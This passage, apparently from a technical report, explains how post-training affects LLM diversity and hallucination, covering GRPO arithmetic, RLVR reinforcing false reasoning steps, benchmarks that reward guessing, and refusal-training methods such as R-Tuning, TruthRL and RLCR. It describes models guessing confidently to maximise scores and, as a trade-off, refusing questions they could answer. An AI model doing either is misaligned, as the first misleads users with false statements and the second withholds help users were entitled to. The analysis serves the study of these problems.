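| β = 0.5 (power of 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| β = 0.1 (power of 6) | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

Even a perfect reward model would reproduce this bias, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove it.

The evidence for typicality bias is good, but the size of the bias is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and base models may give clear writing a higher probability. Part of what Zhang and colleagues call typicality may therefore be quality. Variety can also collapse without the bias, because training with a weak KL penalty will exaggerate any small difference in reward.

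### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety in finished models by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the embeddings of the answers, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

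For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much repetition is normal.

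In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, most models asked for a metaphor about time answered that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest contained many less common comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but much of that variety came from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

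These studies tested finished models without their base versions, so they can't show how much of the repetition comes from post-training. Different models could also be alike because they share pre-training data or were trained on one another's output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When researchers asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option, even though the models could correctly describe an even distribution. The paper traces this failure to post-training.

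The gap between describing and choosing suggests a remedy, which Zhang and colleagues tested. They asked for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this approach produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, with no loss of factual accuracy in their tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Post-trained models can therefore still produce many of the alternatives, but they rarely do so in response to an ordinary request.

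## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and its effect on factual errors

RLVR does not reward flattery or a confident tone by themselves. But the check usually covers only the final answer, and recent models write long passages of reasoning first, so the reward for the answer also applies to every statement in the reasoning, true or false.

### Eight answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for RLVR. As Jiang and colleagues explain, it replaces PPO's value model with a comparison inside a group. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

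Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times, and two of the answers end in the right number, 408. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones.

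Because the reward depends on the final result, training can reinforce mistakes and discourage correct steps. If a right answer puts 17 × 4 at 78 before correcting it, training makes the slip more likely along with the correction. Training also makes the correct steps in a wrong answer less likely, even if the only error is in the last line. Much of this cancels out over many samples, because correct steps appear more often in right answers. But a particular false remark may appear only once, and then whether training makes it more or less likely depends on whether that one answer ended correctly.

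The size of the update depends on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore avoids the problem in the imitation argument, since it never trains the model towards an annotator's answer that the model couldn't have produced itself. But this reward gives "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer, so in a group with two right answers, training discourages both equally.

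### Long reasoning, checking and backtracking

A check that catches a mistake makes the final answer more likely to be correct, so RLVR can reinforce checking without anyone demonstrating it. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, developed longer reasoning and began to reflect on its own work. But reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly organised text that mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these problems by doing some SFT first.

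In studies that Hu, Gu and colleagues review, the models' reasoning first became shorter during training while they picked up basic skills, then grew longer as they learned to plan and link the steps. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that base models which already checked their work, backtracked and set themselves smaller goals improved with reinforcement learning, while models without these habits gained little from the same training.

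It is less clear how much a model benefits from checking its work as it answers. One of the reviewed studies found that this reflection rarely changed the answer the model had already reached. Training on reasoning that contained reflection still made the model's first answer more accurate.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts.

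Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and RLVR raises that to 60%. Given 100 attempts, the base model solves the problem at least once 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so the trained model's advantage almost disappears. On this view, RLVR concentrates probability on solutions that the base model could already find. Work on model internals reviewed by Hu, Gu and colleagues also supports this view, because it found signals for backtracking in base models before any reinforcement learning.

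Liu and colleagues (2025), however, found that after reinforcement learning, models could produce solutions that their base models did not. The experiments in which SFT first taught basic skills separately may reconcile the two results, because reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine those skills in new ways.

Pass@k has weaknesses as a test of ability. A base model can reach the right number by luck when a question has few plausible answers. And if a model would need a billion attempts to find a proof, it makes little practical difference that the proof was "already there". The evidence for sharpening is strong for the models and problems tested, but it doesn't show a limit on what longer training can achieve.

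If a model never produces an obscure painter's correct birthplace in any of its samples, RLVR cannot teach it that fact. RLVR can only make the model better at recalling what it has stored, or more willing to guess.

### PersonQA and the change from o1 to o3

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, along with results that many news stories took as a sign that reasoning models were becoming less truthful. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA asks about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects. OpenAI reported these rates:

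| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, which increases the number of both correct and incorrect claims. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results partly to its small size, because smaller models contain less knowledge.

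If both rates count all questions, as their totals suggest, o1 left 37% of PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, a net increase of 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. The error rate among attempted questions was 25% for o1 and 36% for o3.

These results don't show that RLVR caused the rise, because o1 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the results. Willison doubted that they justified dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA.

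### What developers reported in 2026

The PersonQA figures describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI reported significant advances in reducing hallucinations with GPT-5, whose reasoning version succeeded o3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported mistakes. Since those mistakes came from earlier models, the test may favour a newer one. Its results also can't be compared with PersonQA scores.

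Other recent results show the same trade-off as the change from o1 to o3. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Leading models also differ in how they make this trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. It must therefore have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which puts its hallucination rate above 50%. A model with only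 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8%, so a low rate can reflect frequent abstention more than wide knowledge.

### Unanswerable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested more directly whether rewarding right answers makes models less likely to abstain. They used PPO to train four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems with no answer, and counted any response other than "I don't know" as a hallucination.

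Refusals fell in all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems dropped from 30% to 8%. In one example, the problem gave the average of a run of consecutive numbers after someone erased one of them, but not the first number in the run. The trained model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

This is what the reward encourages. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned anything. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which had removed a necessary fact, for example, or made a condition ambiguous. For those problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version:

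| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals, unanswerable competition maths | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
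| Accuracy, 2023 American competition problems | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems and lost some accuracy on answerable ones. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. At a 50% share, average accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

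Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, because refusals also rose on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since all the factual questions were unanswerable and all the answerable tests were in maths. A model that refused every factual question would have scored perfectly on them. Models can also detect a missing condition in a maths problem from the prompt alone, which doesn't show that they can detect gaps in their memory. There is strong evidence for the drop in refusals and for the remedy in maths, but the factual result needs a test that mixes questions the model can and can't answer.

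### False statements that lead to a right answer

Rewarding a correct answer can also reinforce false statements the model makes before giving it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" but says along the way that the mountain is in Arizona. Because the reward depends only on the name, training also makes the false statement more likely.

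They trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question. Some training runs started from finished models and used TriviaQA. The rest used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, they started from base models, trained them further on the texts and then applied SFT, so that the models had to answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 3,609 training questions and 1,000 test questions.

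The measurement had four steps:

1. For each question that the model got right in some samples but not all, they picked one right answer at random.
2. GPT-4.1-mini found a false statement in its reasoning, checking it against the story or the web.
3. GPT-4.1-mini turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three invented alternatives.
4. They put this question to the starting model and to eight checkpoints saved during training.

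The memorisation score is

m = average rate of choosing the falsehood after the update − rate just before it

If models chose a set of falsehoods 40% of the time before training on them and 45% of the time afterwards, the score would be 5 points. Atmakuru and Goyal also calculated it for falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on, and for falsehoods from answers that ended wrong. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

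| Source of the falsehood | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers that ended right | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Answers to questions not used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Training answers that ended wrong | −0.17 | −1.98 |

The first two rows average 4.83 and 0.17 points overall. The gap appeared in every model on both datasets, and the rise persisted through a second pass over the data. PPO gave similar results. A small KL penalty, tested only on QuALITY, reduced the score by just 0.52 points on average.

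The last row helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing at length. Both kinds of training answer contained reasoning, but recall rose clearly only when the reasoning had led to a correct answer.

On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.8 points for false statements that the model later retracted in its reasoning and 3.9 for those it did not retract, with no statistically significant difference in any model. This is because GRPO gives a retracted statement the same advantage as the rest of the answer. The effect was strongest for questions with few right answers, where each right answer has the largest advantage. Difficulty may also contribute, because models probably know less about the subjects of hard questions.

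### Limits of the multiple-choice test

Choosing a falsehood from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't treat their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary use. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the false statement after the original question. That probability rose sharply after training on answers that reached the correct result, but not for questions left out of training. This measure is closer to ordinary writing, but it still doesn't show how often users would see the falsehood.

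The multiple-choice test may be particularly uninformative about retracted statements. Training makes both the falsehood and its retraction more likely, so in ordinary use the model may repeat the falsehood and then correct it, but multiple-choice scoring doesn't count the correction.

The answer options also usually left out the true answer. In a check of 200 questions from each dataset, it never appeared among the options for QuALITY, so even a model able to recognise it could not choose it. For TriviaQA, it appeared in 39 questions. On those 39, the models chose the true answer 27 times at the start and 15 times after one pass through the training data, while choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The numbers are small, but this is the most worrying result, because the models chose the true answer less often even when it was available. Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores.

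The models already favoured many of these falsehoods before the relevant update, so RLVR strengthened these errors more than it created them. Before that update, the models chose the falsehoods 35% to 48% of the time on TriviaQA and 61% to 80% on QuALITY, compared with 25% for random guessing.

When "None of the above" replaced one of the alternatives, models chose it 7.2 points less often after training on a falsehood from a right answer, but about 7.9 points more often after training on one from a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model's willingness to reject a falsehood depends on the reward, not that RLVR always reduces it. Because the two effects go in opposite directions, the average effect on all the falsehoods a model produces during training must be smaller than 4.83 points.

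### Does reasoning help a model recall facts?

After two passes through the data, the same training also raised accuracy on questions held out for testing by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 points on TriviaQA. The models had not trained on those questions, so the reward couldn't have taught them the answers directly. They may have become better at searching their memory, but they may also have learned the answer format or become more likely to guess. To tell whether the reasoning itself improved accuracy, researchers would need to compare these models with versions trained to answer without reasoning first.

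Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Hu, Gu and colleagues, found that giving models more computation when they answer did not reliably improve factual accuracy. OpenAI's results for Astra also suggest that better factual accuracy need not depend on long reasoning, since Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was largest at very low reasoning settings.

Studies of the whole training process have produced mixed results. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe a study in which SFT followed by RLVR reduced hallucination, while either method alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after SFT. The earlier checkpoint comparisons, on fabricated citations and biographies, are more reassuring, although preference training may explain some of the improvement in biographies.

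Song and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that the reward matters. They changed a tenth of the problems while keeping the models and the algorithm the same, and the three larger models went from refusing almost none of the unanswerable questions to refusing most of them. Longer reasoning can't easily explain a change that large.

Checking only the final answer does not penalise false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal found falsehoods in 27% to 55% of the sentences in responses with correct final answers. One remedy is to check each statement in the reasoning as well, but this takes a lot of work, and penalising every false statement could discourage a model from proposing an idea, testing it and rejecting it, which is part of what makes long reasoning useful in maths.

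## Training a model to say it does not know

The maths models that Song and colleagues trained stopped saying they did not know because their training did not reward it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to rank models create the same incentive, and that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero.

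Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64 points to the first model's 60, although it also makes 36 false statements.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses c points. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

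p > c/(1 + c)

For the model that thinks the painter has a 60% chance of having been born in Lyon, the penalty decides whether to answer:

| Penalty c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for "Lyon" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | "Lyon" |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | "Lyon" |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

A test with a confidence threshold of t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. (Kalai and colleagues' paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the first example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 28. Any penalty above one ninth of a point would put the cautious model ahead, because only one in ten of the guesser's guesses was right.

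Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the instructions leave out the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so no single model will be best for every possible penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to all of them, an ability they call behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

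### Are benchmarks to blame?

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right.

This shows that benchmarks give developers an incentive to train models that guess, but not how much that incentive affects training. Developers choose the training reward, and they could penalise wrong answers and accept a slightly lower place on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues think few will, because a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models for differently scored benchmarks. Song and colleagues' experiment shows that the training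 reward matters. It doesn't show whether benchmarks influence which reward developers choose.

A developer could also train a model to guess in tests and be careful elsewhere. The proposed remedy depends on the same flexibility, since the model has to change its behaviour when the instructions state a new threshold. If models can do that reliably, a benchmark that rewards guessing need not make them guess in ordinary conversation. The incentive does more harm if the habit of guessing spreads beyond tests, and Song and colleagues' models kept guessing even though their prompts told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know.

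For some tasks, it is reasonable not to penalise wrong answers. SWE-bench asks a model to fix faults in software and runs tests on the result. A failed fix that the tests catch wastes some of the user's time, whereas a false drug dose that nobody checks could do much more harm. A benchmark with explicit thresholds could set t to zero for tasks like SWE-bench and tell the model to make its best guess.

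Kalai and colleagues expect new hallucination benchmarks to have little effect if the existing ones stay unchanged, because so many of those reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

At least one general ranking has since changed to give models some credit for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. According to the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index bases 10% of its total score on accuracy in a factual recall test and another 5% on avoiding wrong answers in that test.

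Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for grading responses. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and some errors are much worse than others. The threshold rule is clearest for short factual questions, where a program can sort almost every response into one of these categories.

### SFT on matched refusals

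The simplest way to teach a model to say it does not know is to include "I don't know" answers in its supervised fine-tuning data. Kang and colleagues' short-answer experiments showed that these answers have to be paired with questions the model itself cannot answer.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) finds the gaps by testing the model before training it:

1. The model answers every question in an ordinary training set.
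2. The researchers compare its answers with the correct ones and divide the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. They add a question asking whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result.

In another version, which doesn't require the correct answers, researchers sample several of the model's answers to each question and treat wide disagreement among them as a sign that the model is unsure.

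The models became better at separating questions they could answer from those they couldn't, including on datasets they hadn't trained on. This suggests that they had learned to respond to some general sign of uncertainty instead of memorising a list of hard questions. That generalisation matters because no training set can cover every gap in a model's knowledge.

The main drawback is that the model declines questions it could have answered. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled unknown facts with "I don't know", the model lost one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. By the threshold rule, this trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

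Some needless refusals come from the labels. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, a single test labels the question "sure" or "unsure" largely by luck. Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe two further problems. Questions that look nearly the same to the model can get opposite labels, so the model also refuses questions it could answer. The labels can also go out of date during training, because the model becomes able to answer questions it failed before. Their successor to R-Tuning, CRaFT, chooses examples using the model's certainty as well as its correctness, and takes account of how the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning.

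### Preferences built from the model's own answers

If a model can accurately describe half of a person's life, "I don't know" is a poor response to a request for their biography. The model instead needs to learn which claims to leave out.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used preference pairs for this. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the model and scored each answer by how many of its claims were true. In each pair, the more accurate answer became the preferred one, and they trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They scored the claims in two ways:

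- Against Wikipedia, using FActScore, a tool that splits a text into separate claims and looks for support for each
- Against the model's own consistency, by turning each claim into a question, sampling many answers and measuring how often they agreed

The second method needs no reference text. It works only because a model's answers to the same question tend to agree with each other more when they are right. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, the training will reinforce the mistake.

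With 7-billion-parameter models, the error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's official chat version for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. The two training recipes also differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of the preference pairs alone.

This method largely avoids the problem in the imitation argument. The model writes both answers in each pair, so it is never trained to reproduce a fact that only an annotator knew. The preferred answer may still contain a lucky guess, but over many pairs, most of the true claims will be ones the model has some basis for.

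*FLAME* (2024) applies the idea to a general assistant based on Llama 2 70B. Its pilot study on biographies compared fine-tuning a model on its own answers with fine-tuning it on answers it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The answers written with retrieval were more accurate but produced a less accurate model. This directly supports the imitation argument, since those answers contained facts the model hadn't learned.

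They therefore sorted the SFT instructions by whether they call for facts. For creative requests and advice, they kept the human answers. For factual requests, they used answers that the base model had written after seeing a few examples. In the preference stage, they added pairs ranked for factual accuracy to the usual pairs ranked for helpfulness. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than a model trained with a standard recipe, and the judge preferred each model's answers to general instructions about equally often.

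A score based on the share of true claims has an obvious loophole, though:

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Brief | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Training a model only on the share of its claims that are true favours the brief answer, which gives the reader ten fewer facts. Researchers who use such scores should therefore also report how many true claims each model makes. Becker and colleagues did so and found that their strictest filter had halved the number of supported claims.

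### Reward models that err on the low side

Kang and colleagues dealt with the loophole by scoring the number of true and false claims in a long answer instead of the proportion that were true. Each true claim added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3, the same values as in their short-answer experiments. Omitting a claim scored 0, so the model should include one only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

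FActScore could supply these rewards, but it is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of them. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the scores. The reward model has gaps in its own knowledge, so it can misjudge unfamiliar claims. The researchers predicted that scoring false claims too high would do more harm than scoring them too low, because high scores reward the language model for inventing more such claims, while low scores teach it to leave them out.

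The usual way of collecting training data makes the harmful mistake more likely. Suppose the reward model learns from answers that a stronger model wrote. Many will contain facts that are true but unfamiliar to the reward model, and it will learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model learns from a different set of answers:

1. They fine-tune a base model to write biographies or plot summaries.
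2. This model writes answers to a set of prompts.
3. FActScore labels each answer.
4. They train the reward model on those labels, starting from the same base model.

The writer and the reward model now have the same gaps in knowledge. Topics unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the writer, so the writer's claims about them are mostly wrong. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

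They tested this with Llama 2 7B. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, and it greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar topics. The conservative one did not. After PPO training against each of them, the average share of true facts was:

| Task | SFT only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
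| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

At every level of unfamiliarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer claims.

The conservative model gave less detail on less familiar subjects. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named its two stars, Lillian Gish and Bette Davis, along with a town and the sisters' names. The conservative model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model invented a furry yellow dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The conservative model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

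The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of caution. The conservative reward model was trained on text from a Llama 2 model and also scored text from a Llama 2 model during PPO. The standard one was trained on text from GPT-3.5, so it may have made more mistakes of every kind. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final results, so any systematic errors in it would have made the trained models look better than they were. Each model did only one task, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a general assistant.

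### Rewards with three outcomes

For short questions with an answer key, developers don't need a reward model. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The threshold rule puts the break-even point at 50%, but nobody has to tell the model its chance of being right, because GRPO estimates it from the group of answers to each question. Here is the advantage that "I don't know" receives in three groups of eight answers:

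| Answers in the group | Reward of 1 or 0 | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −1.73 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 0 | +1.73 |

Training with the ordinary reward never favours abstention. The three-part reward discourages abstention when right answers outnumber wrong ones and encourages it otherwise. In the last row, the three-part reward teaches the model to abstain on a question from which it would otherwise learn nothing.

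Across four tests of factual knowledge, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and raised a combined truthfulness score by 21.1%. It worked for both Qwen and Llama models, with and without retrieved documents.

A model trained to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold will withhold some right answers. If the threshold is above 40%, an ideally trained model will decline all ten questions in a set where it has a 40% chance of being right on each, losing four right answers on average to avoid six wrong ones. Someone brainstorming might prefer to see the guesses. A fixed reward sets the same threshold for every user, unless developers vary the penalty for wrong answers during training and state it in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

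Like Schulman's plan, the method also depends on the model already abstaining sometimes before the reinforcement learning starts.

### Rewarding a stated probability

A model that states its confidence doesn't need a fixed threshold, because users can apply their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained models to end their reasoning with an answer and the probability that it is right. Their method, RLCR, uses the last of the four rewards compared earlier. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated probability.

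The risk with such a reward is that the model might choose an easy answer to be calibrated about, instead of the best answer. The algebra shows that it has no reason to. If the model states its true chance of being right, so that q equals p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average score rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the most likely answer still scores highest. "Lyon, 60%" scores 0.36 points on average and "Lille, 40%" scores 0.16. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0.

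Not every proper penalty has this property. A logarithmic penalty, for example, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average if it honestly stated 50% confidence. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RLCR cut the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Calibration also improved on tasks outside the training data, but the calibration error there was often still large.

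RLCR's main drawback is the burden it puts on the reader. The model still answers every question, so a false statement appears with a low confidence score beside it, and the method helps only people who notice the score and act on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that explicit probabilities can also sound unnatural, as in an answer that gives someone's birthday with 1/365 certainty.

### Signals of knowledge inside the model

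All of these methods assume that a model's internal state differs depending on whether it knows something. Researchers have found such a difference, at least for names.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families with sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona". The researchers asked each model about athletes, films, cities and songs, and recorded which of them it could recall facts about. Some internal features were active mainly on names the model recognised, and others mainly on names it didn't.

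Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about familiar people. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature seemed to work partly by disrupting the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features still controlled refusals in the chat model. Pre-training had therefore already produced a signal for familiar names, and post-training apparently connected it to refusal. This could explain how R-Tuning's refusals carried over to new datasets, since SFT may only need to teach a model to use a signal it already has.

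Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppressed this group, and the model answered basketball. When it was asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the group stayed active, and the model said that it couldn't answer. The researchers then artificially activated the features for familiar names, and the model said that Batkin played chess.

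This suggests how a post-trained model can hallucinate even though it declines by default. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model recognised his name, which suppressed its tendency to decline, but it didn't have the right fact available, and it named a famous paper by other people. The mechanism does not seem to distinguish between recognising a name and knowing a particular fact about that person.

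The evidence that these features cause the behaviour is good, because both groups changed the features and saw the behaviour change as predicted. It is less certain how widely the finding applies. The Anthropic team worked with a simplified copy of one model's computations, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies also concentrated on names, and a model may have no equally clear signal of what it doesn't know about a legal rule or a drug's side effects.

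### How to read AA-Omniscience

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model knows and whether it refrains from answering when it does not know. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields and come from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, reports a net score, which uses the threshold rule with a penalty of 1, and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is easier to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

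A rate of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of a model's answers are wrong. It means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time. Three invented models show how far the figures can diverge:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 |
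| Knows less, rarely guesses | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 58 | 54 |
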